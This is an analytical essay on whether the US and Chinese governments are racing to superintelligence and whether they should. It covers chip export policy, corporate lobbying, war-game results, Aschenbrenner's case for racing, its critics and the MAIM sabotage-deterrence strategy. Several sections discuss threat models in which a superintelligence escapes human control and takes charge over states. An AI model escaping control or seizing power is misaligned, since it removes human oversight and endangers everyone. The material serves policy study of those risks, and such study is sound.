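Some of this competition crosses borders without help from governments. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and of training their own models on the outputs. A company might do that to any competitor, foreign or domestic.

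Both governments also promote their industries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for "global dominance" and proposes to achieve it by cutting regulation, speeding up data center construction and exporting American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on "the American technology stack". This goal of market share helps explain the administration's policy on selling advanced chips to China, which the Biden administration had restricted from October 2022. The Trump administration let sales of some Nvidia chips resume, which Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports angered national security experts in Washington, and later allowed the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Selling chips to a competitor can make sense for a country that wants customers, but it makes much less sense if that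 country expects the first superintelligence to decide the race.

China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. In October 2018, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi Jinping told his country to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a more recent investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, also promotes its use across industries. The government wants to depend less on foreign chips too. After Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the security of its products, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) predicted a harder push for self-sufficiency "from software to silicon and back".

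State support does not make a company an arm of the state. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke point out in The Wire China that China passed a law in April 2025 promising private firms stronger rights, and that the party's leading journals were calling for an "effective market", though they add that these reforms are at an early stage. The Chinese government still has great power over companies, but it seems to want AI companies to make money and spread the technology, and some of them will do that by undercutting one another.

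### Armed forces

The US military is buying AI quickly. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered more AI into military systems, he said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". This is evidence of a racing attitude in a part of the government that can act on it.

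The figures for China are harder to judge because the Chinese government publishes no comparable breakdown of its military budget. It did predict in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare" was coming. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company sold AI services to the Pentagon and received a $249 million deal in 2022.

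Even a vigorous military competition would not establish the fourth claim, because a navy can buy software that finds submarines without believing that superintelligence is possible. Arbel and Tokson also argue that such a competition has no finish line, because each side keeps adding capabilities and copying the other's. This is an objection to the race metaphor, but it doesn't settle what governments are trying to do, since they could be pursuing a finish line that doesn't exist.

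### Are governments trying to build superintelligence first?

The clearest American evidence for this claim is that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. Politicians of both parties use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China"). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else.

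A commission that advises Congress can't start a program, and a president who wants to win at AI may be thinking of exports. The Biden administration is a better candidate for a government that was racing to AGI. After the release of ChatGPT, several of its officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would have lasting dominance. Axios reported in January 2025 that these officials privately described every move as a way "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". If that is accurate, part of the American government was already racing, mainly by denying China chips, while it left private companies to build AGI.

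Trump's officials are divided. One White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, thought predictions of imminent AGI were harmful and had been "effectively proven wrong". American chip policy moved in opposite directions under two presidents who both said they wanted to beat China, so the claim that "the United States is racing to superintelligence" may be true of some officials in some years.

The evidence is weaker still for China. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a phrase that doesn't commit the government to any path. China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. As of May 2026, the government had made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, as a serious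 state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had earlier reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that current methods would be enough to reach AGI.

The Chinese government also encourages companies to give their models away. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) quotes Xi calling for "open-source development and openness" at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A state that expected a small lead in AI to bring it world dominance would be foolish to let its rivals download the models. But openness suits a country that is behind, because it attracts outside developers and weakens the leading country's companies. China might become more secretive if it took the lead.

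This evidence might not reveal a secret program, which would leave few traces in public plans, although a very large one would need chips and electricity that foreign governments might notice. Policy can also change faster than five-year plans, and Chinese leaders who doubted in 2025 that AGI was near have since seen much more capable models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that two different groups may support many of the same policies, which complicates all such readings. One group wants its country to win a race to superintelligence. The other thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but considers AI an important ordinary technology in a tense rivalry. It is therefore hard to tell from a subsidy for data centers which group is in charge.

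### Who promoted the story of a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's best-known work on the subject, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), compares how people in the West and in China talk about AI competition. He argues that the story of the two countries racing for dominance started out as "a fiction" and largely still is one. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that hardly anyone outside the West describes AI in these terms. He does not dismiss superintelligence, and thinks AI might plausibly reach a point where the leader could keep its lead indefinitely. But he argues that China's government has not been trying to get there first, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

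In April 2026 he published *When the Chips Are Down* with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It treats technology companies and investors as power brokers, and traces how they used the threat of China to win policies they wanted. One of the four wrote Transformer's investigation, which is based largely on this paper. The investigation follows the story through advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to government, defense contracts and the careers of officials, with comments from specialists on China.

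It gives several examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI, in its comments on the AI Action Plan, mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

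These examples show that companies used the story to ask for things, but it is harder to show that companies caused the government's fear of China. Officials who were already afraid might have hired the same people and signed the same contracts. Transformer itself traces American alarm to the plan that China's State Council published in 2017. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews academic and policy writing and gives more weight to the state. It attributes the idea of an AI cold war largely to officials and policy pundits who saw AI as key to national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

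The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that democracies would stay ahead. Nvidia opposed them, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic's position was closer to Biden's policy and Nvidia's to Trump's. The claim that "Silicon Valley sold Washington a race" is therefore a little too simple, because several groups of companies were promoting different ideas of the race to different parts of the government.

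The case that China is not racing for superintelligence also has fewer independent sources than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an author of the article in The Wire China and of the paper behind Transformer's investigation, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on him for part of its argument. The strongest support for the case comes from the Chinese policy documents, which anyone can check.

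### States that race through companies

In each game of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each turn represents about two years, and in it each team chooses up to two policies and decides how to spend its research effort. The teams commit to their choices at the same time and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

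The facilitators saw three kinds of race. Sometimes only companies raced, especially when governments left them alone. In most games, states raced through companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, states raced directly, which often required them to nationalize companies first because the companies were better at research. More than one kind of race could happen in the same game.

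Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. American company teams usually sided with the US government, but they wanted favorable rules in return and often acted without its knowledge. The US government rarely nationalized companies fully. Instead, it formed partnerships in which the company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI, while the government provided military protection.

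A race among companies could still end in a conflict between states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. They also report that no team delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game.

The exercise supplies a believable linking premise, that states enter the race by attaching themselves to companies already in it, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they drew their conclusions from memory, helped by written reports on only 17 of the 43 games. The rules let companies move ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies often did. Of the 35 games held in person or otherwise tied to a place, 21 were in Britain, 7 were in the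 United States, and none was in China. Players' decisions to make Beijing and Tencent act as one may therefore reflect Western ideas about China more than how China works.

### One American strategy?

People make the same mistake about the United States. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. House Speaker Mike Johnson said America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI labs accountable for what they made, but also to stay ahead.

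Qi's article in the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, presented this dispute as superficial, citing Chinese experts who said that both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. There is some truth in this, since Amodei had asked for stricter controls on chip exports in the same letter and both camps talked about China constantly.

But people who share an aim can disagree about a policy, and this policy would make a large difference to China. The most capable American models would arrive later if the company leaders got their way, but not if Johnson did. The experts also gave the two camps different motives. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that officials wanted to uphold American dominance, while the companies were nervous about Chinese competitors and hoped that everyone else would slow down "while they keep running". If he is right,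 each company is seeking an advantage over the others rather than carrying out a joint national strategy.

Treating the article as China's view would be equally careless. Two days before it appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the same debate by criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling on all parties to promote AI for the good of humanity.

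American writers often make a similar mistake when they say that China is evading the controls on chips. Smugglers brought in banned chips, Nvidia made and sold chips designed to fall just below the legal limit, Chinese companies bought them, and the Chinese government invested in domestic production. Some of these groups may have been working together, but writers who say "China" did all this are assuming that they were.

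### How would we know that a race had begun between states?

A race among companies can draw in governments. Companies may persuade officials that the country's survival depends on them. A military may come to rely on a few suppliers and want to keep them ahead. Or a foreign government may mistake a company's ambition for a national plan and respond with a plan of its own.

Arbel and Tokson call the race a hyperstition, a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Talk of a race can therefore start a security dilemma between governments that were not yet racing. Transformer reports an example from July 2025, when the American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai as the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing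 for safety rules. This is only one conversation, but it suggests how American talk of a race can weaken opposition to racing in China.

Speeches and budgets are poor evidence that this has happened, since they are just as consistent with a government promoting its industry. Better evidence would be a government giving up something valuable to reach superintelligence sooner, or to keep a rival from reaching it.

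| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Takes chips from profitable uses for one state project | Private companies own most of the computing power | No concerted move to centralize it as of May 2026 |
| Gives up sales to hold back the rival | Yes from 2022, though it has since loosened the rules | Encourages companies to share their models |
| Makes research secret | Companies keep secrets, largely for commercial reasons | Many leading models are public, but officials have warned AI leaders not to travel to the US |
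| Adopts superintelligence as an official goal | A commission proposed this for AGI in 2024 | Plans to "explore" paths to general AI |

The restrictions of 2022 are the best American example. The nearest Chinese one is the warning about travel. Reuters reported that Chinese authorities feared that AI experts might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. Neither example comes close to the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that American and Chinese researchers worked together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. A sharp fall in joint papers would be a warning sign, particularly if governments had ordered it.

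Talks between the governments are less informative, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for years while building more of them. The United States and China were considering official discussions about AI in May 2026, and in September Axios reported that they had agreed to a dialogue.

The argument between Amodei and Johnson may be a better guide. For years, companies had cited China as a reason for the government not to slow them down. When some of their leaders asked for a slower pace, politicians gave the same reason for refusing to require one. This suggests that fear of China could keep the government from restraining AI even if the companies that had encouraged that fear changed their minds. It doesn't show that the American government is racing to superintelligence, because refusing to impose a moratorium is different from ordering companies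 to speed up.

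## Does it follow that a country must race?

Whether or not the United States is already racing to superintelligence, many people argue that it should. The best-known version of their argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes roughly this argument:

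1. AI companies will soon be able to build superintelligence.
2. The first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other state.
3. The Chinese government is trying to get it first, or will try once it understands what is at stake.
4. The world will be better off if "we", the free world, get it first.
5. Therefore, the US government must race.

A different actor appears in every line, so the argument needs linking premises as well as the ones listed.

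Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show that a technological lead can be decisive. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the coalition's did. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the losing side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

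In 2024 he thought that China's leaders had not yet recognized the importance of AGI. He expected that they would, and could then compete by stealing American algorithms and building more power plants. In the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States' total capacity.

He gives two reasons for wanting the free world to win. A dictator with superintelligence could command robot soldiers and police who never rebel, so the dictatorship might last forever. And a country that led by two years rather than two months would have time to slow down for safety at a critical moment. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. He thinks the United States should instead offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win.

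*Against racing to AGI* distinguishes two versions of arguments for racing. In the moral version, a country should race because its victory would be better for the world. In the self-interested version, it should race because a rival's victory would threaten its security. The second version is easier to defend, since an American official who relies on it doesn't have to show that people in India or Brazil would be better off under American dominance.

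### What American officials say in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a shorter version of the argument. In June 2026 he said the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

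These statements are about AI in general and do not mention superintelligence, but it is hard to see why nothing else would matter unless a lead in AI brought something like a decisive strategic advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead would be in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories that use AI or better defenses against hackers. Drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains, which a better model does not automatically provide.

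Bessent doesn't share Aschenbrenner's view that talks must wait until America has clearly won. He said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026). In November he described a dialogue between the two governments that covers testing advanced models and communicating about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

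### Who are "we"?

Aschenbrenner writes that American technology companies have bet more on AI than anyone in China, and "consequently, we are well ahead." He shifts from the companies to "we" within one sentence. Bessent made a similar move in September, according to 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language news site in Canada. He treated Anthropic as part of "us" when he compared countries, illustrating America's strength with the company's growth from a few technologists during the pandemic into a business that might be worth $2 trillion. At the same event, he treated it as separate from "us" when he said that AI companies, including Anthropic, had done a terrible job of talking to the towns where data centers go up.

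If an American company builds superintelligence first, the free world has won only if the US government controls the company, the public controls the government, and someone controls the AI. The argument omits these linking premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only 51 percent.

**Does the government control the company?** Aschenbrenner argues in another essay, *IV. The Project*, that it will. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence. One of his reasons is that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government project. He also expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions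 on chips and power. He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than nationalization.

The government had not taken over the labs by late 2026, though it still could. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the reasoning behind the prediction. If AGI were a single machine that could do anything on command, governments would fight to control it. But if it is more like a supply of intelligence that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools, a government could keep military uses secret without owning the whole industry.

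Without this link, cutting regulation may help an American company get superintelligence without giving it to the American government. It may even help China. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to stop the most determined attacks by powerful states. Aschenbrenner agrees that the labs are insecure, and thinks they are close to handing superintelligence to China. Someone who accepts his premises should therefore want better security at least as urgently as faster progress.

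**Does the public control the government?** Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, laws and customs that have restrained American governments for centuries, such as the custom that generals refuse illegal orders. But robot soldiers would remove that protection in the United States as well as in China. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to dominate other countries would also let whoever controls it dominate their own, whether that is a company, the head of the project or part of the national security establishment. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to be fast and secret.

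Aschenbrenner notes that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of a new one. Katzke and Futerman think the AI itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, and doubt anyone could work out how to build such an AI during a race.

However, the argument for racing is comparative. Someone could think American democracy has only an even chance of surviving an American victory and still prefer that victory to rule by the Chinese Communist Party. But they should value the victory less than if they were confident that democracy would survive, and accept less risk of war or extinction to achieve it.

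**Does the winner control the AI?** Aschenbrenner admits that superintelligence might escape human control. He proposes that the leader use part of its lead to work on safety, for example by delaying for six months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this requires a government that cares about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. It would also be hard to do if several competing companies shared the lead, because they would all have to slow down together. Aschenbrenner uses this difficulty as another argument for a government project.

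Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run loss-of-control risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Bauschard sees a contradiction, since Amodei warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control. Amodei could reply that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, but he would need to show that they will still be more careful when racing.

### Could a faster race be safer?

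The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks AGI's arrival is less dangerous than the period before it, when governments can't tell what their rivals' AI can do and may assume the worst. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Shortening that period before AGI would leave less time for such mistakes. AGI might then help prevent crises by showing leaders how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side.

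Kreps assumes that governments and companies will be open enough for others to follow their progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

Kreps's argument is about the stability of the international system, and it supports going faster but not trying to win. A government that wants a decisive strategic advantage has good reason to hide its progress, which would bring back the uncertainty that worries her. Even openness might not help, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it makes a race between states more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide the outcome, as in the race Aschenbrenner describes. Kreps also expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years. If it is only a few years away, the period of uncertainty will be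 short anyway, and governments would gain less by shortening it.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger. Companies used to sometimes hold finished models back for months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. This evidence about companies is relevant to a race between states if the states rely on those companies to compete, but a government project might be more or less careful.

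### The Manhattan trap

The most ambitious reply to the argument for racing is an internal critique, which accepts the argument's assumptions and tries to show that they support a different conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. They also assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence can do, and care most about their own survival.

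On these assumptions, China's government would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the Americans finished. Katzke and Futerman describe three situations in which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war:

- China's leaders don't understand what superintelligence can do. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
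- The United States hides how close it is. This is unlikely to work, because other countries can watch its data centers, energy use and supply chains.
- China's leaders think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and neither side can spare time for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal the American models, the United States loses its lead, and if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

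The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped. It would also have to improve extremely quickly, because otherwise other countries would see the lead coming and catch up or intervene. The faster it improves, the less time anyone has to learn to control it.

All this shows that a race is dangerous, but a country might still rationally choose a dangerous race over something worse. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. A state that cares only about survival would consider that as bad as losing control, so it should go ahead.

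An agreement that lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent would make stopping the safer choice. Katzke and Futerman think this could work because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centers. They also believe the two countries are in a stag hunt, in which case inspections would not have to be perfect. Aschenbrenner disagrees because he thinks a secret crash program could win in months. So the two sides agree about how much is at stake and disagree mainly about how easily a country could cheat.

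Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centers would be extremely risky. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

### Testing the other assumptions

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting that AGI is near, that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rival is pursuing it. They argue that even then, racing has drawbacks that its supporters underestimate.

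Supporters of racing often say that the main danger is AI that pursues the wrong goals, and that safety researchers need more advanced AI to fix this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone could use obedient AI to seize power. A frightened state could start a preventive war. Many smaller disruptions could add up until society breaks down. Or people could gradually hand over control to obedient AIs. Solving the technical problem of AI's goals would not remove these dangers. Laws, treaties and institutions might help, but they take time to develop, and better AI can speed that up only so much.

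A race also weakens the technical research. Tests for dangerous abilities are much less useful if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next.

Next, they question whether the winner would dominate everyone else. AI might improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. If we number the steps, an AI at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a large lead to dominate, and a rival could reduce that lead by theft or sabotage. A sudden acceleration could produce a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

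They put the stakes in a payoff table. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs a country never does worse by racing, whatever its rival does. The payoffs therefore give a country a reason not to race only if racing makes its rival more likely to race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue.

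Suppose that China would race with a probability of 60 percent if the United States did, but only 30 percent if the United States held back. Racing would then be worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 to the United States, and holding back would be worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If the probability were 60 percent in both cases, racing would still be worth 1.8, but holding back would be worth only 1.2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so these numbers just illustrate how the better choice can depend on whether American restraint would influence China. The evidence on that is limited.

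Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does. They think this situation is unrealistic, partly because they doubt that a race to AGI has begun. So "a country must race" is too strong. At most, the argument shows that a country should race if it can't influence its rival, and if the chances that it will control the AI and that its public will control the government are good enough to justify the danger.

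### Three ways to lose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), by Matthew Rendall and the same two authors, is written for scholars of international relations. It describes three dangers for a country that starts a race.

A country that races might lose, since at most one can win. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, American efforts could also provoke it into becoming a serious competitor.

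Racing might cause a war, even if nobody plans to attack a data center. Countries in a hurry might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Rivals can count each other's missiles but have no good way to measure each other's AI, so each might enter a crisis expecting to win. The world's dependence on Taiwan's chips would also raise the stakes in the already dangerous dispute over the island.

Finally, everyone might lose control of AI. Earlier arms races had the first two dangers but not this one. A country that gained a decisive strategic advantage could end anarchy among states by putting itself in charge of the others. If superintelligence escaped control, it might take that position instead.

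### What if states are not rational single actors?

These critics usually treat states as rational single actors too. Katzke and Futerman do so explicitly, which is fair when they are testing an argument that makes the same assumption. But they also conclude that real governments can cooperate, and that conclusion is weaker if those governments are divided or badly informed.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could trust each other to keep an agreement with little enforcement if each knew the other to be rational, because neither would gain by cheating. But what Putnam calls involuntary defection could still break the agreement, for example if a military agency hid a project from its own diplomats or a company broke the rules. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. Their model is of little use for analyzing that obstacle, because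 in it, a rational state does what is in its interest.

A second problem concerns the concentration of power, one of Katzke and Futerman's three reasons for restraint. It threatens the public but may attract people who expect to hold that power. A leader who hopes to control the winning AI could therefore want a race that is bad for the country.

The other two reasons are stronger. A nuclear war or a runaway superintelligence would endanger presidents and chief executives too, so those who believe in the danger have a personal reason to hold back. Divisions inside a state can even make a race more dangerous. Kreps, for example, worries that a company's mistake could set off a crisis that no government intended.

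Rendall and colleagues partly drop the assumption that a country is a single actor. They compare the technology companies' lobbying with past cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats. If they are right, a government could race because some of its companies benefit, even though the country as a whole does not.

They also recommend that a country share its methods for controlling AI with its rival, which requires very little trust. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A country would be safer if its rival used its methods for controlling AI, even if the rival offered nothing in return.

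The argument for racing is also weaker if states are not rational single actors. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that can take over its companies, keep their secrets, slow down at the right moment and then offer its defeated rival a generous deal. A government that disciplined could probably also keep a treaty, although a treaty would need two such governments and the plan needs only one.

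## Whom does the threat of sabotage deter?

Katzke and Futerman warned that a country's race to superintelligence could provoke a rival to attack. Fear of that attack might also stop the country from racing. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

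Their reasoning runs like this:

1. A state learns that a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, and either would threaten the state's survival.
2. The state threatens to sabotage the project before the rival can finish.
3. If the project continues, the state begins with covert sabotage and moves on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, then wider hostilities. Each stage gives the rival a chance to back down.
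4. Every state expects this treatment, so none makes a bid for dominance.

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they expected MAIM to become "the default regime". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why they think states can already carry out threats of sabotage. The most capable models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would need little persuading, because their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

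### Who has to meet each requirement?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making the consequences look too severe or failure look too likely. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the classic formulation, which combines threats with assurances. The target must believe that it will be attacked if it goes ahead but not if it holds back.

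David Abecassis drew up a checklist of seven conditions for MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt to advanced AI development.) Three of his conditions concern the red line, two concern whether the threat is credible, and two concern how the target weighs costs and benefits. Abecassis took both the deterrer and the deterred to be the governments of the United States and China. Once companies enter the picture, the target's ability to comply becomes a separate condition:

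| Requirement | Who has to meet it | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| A known red line | The threatening government has to draw it, and researchers at the target company have to recognize it | Companies automate their research gradually |
| Detection | The threatening government's intelligence agencies | Most of the evidence is inside private companies |
| Attribution | Each government has to know who is behind a project or an attack | Covert attackers hide, and a company's project may look like a state's |
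| A credible threat | The leaders who would order the attack | An attack could start a war |
| A target able to comply | The government that receives the threat, and the companies it would have to stop | The government may not know about a training run, or may lack the power to stop it |

Deterrence requires that the target be able to comply, and this is where the argument changes level. The threat is directed at a government, but companies decide when to train a model and how much of their research to hand over to AI.

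Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because states own the weapons. A government can obey a demand not to launch its missiles by doing nothing. Private firms helped build the first atomic bombs, but they worked for the government. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford but had no say in what happened to the plutonium. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but that program also belongs to a state. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports that critics of the analogy often point to the role of non-state actors in AI research. She argues that such differences can be instructive.

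The US government could obey a demand that no American company build superintelligence only if it found out what its companies were doing, had the legal power to stop them, and used that power in time. Schelling called a threat meant to make someone act "compellence", and thought it usually harder than deterrence. MAIM would therefore deter a government that had its own project but would have to compel one whose companies did the work. Abecassis adds that a government may let its companies continue for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning. Officials in Washington might think they were leaving the market alone while officials in Beijing saw a national project.

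Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* openly treats both countries as unified actors. Delaney thinks this is somewhat accurate for China but concedes that private companies make key decisions in the United States. The paper adds the linking premise that the US government would probably take a more active role if China began sabotaging American AI. That is plausible, but it describes what would happen after the attacks began, and deterrence has to work before then.

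Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then do serious damage to American AI development, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. If the last figure covers only the government's willingness to back down, the estimate must also include the chance that the government could make companies stop. If that chance is 70 percent, the result falls to about 18 percent.

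### Stopping a project or punishing a country

Sabotage can deter by denial, which makes the project fail, or by punishment, which hurts the country so much that even a successful project would not be worth it. Denial works whether a company or an army owns the project, because neither can train a model in a wrecked data center, but punishment works on a company only if the government that suffers can make it stop. The more MAIM relies on punishment, the more it depends on governments being able to control their companies.

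Abecassis doubts that denial would be enough. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. AI developers can also resume from a saved copy of a model. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace. He admits that this is a limited sample. If he is right, the threat would have to include punishment.

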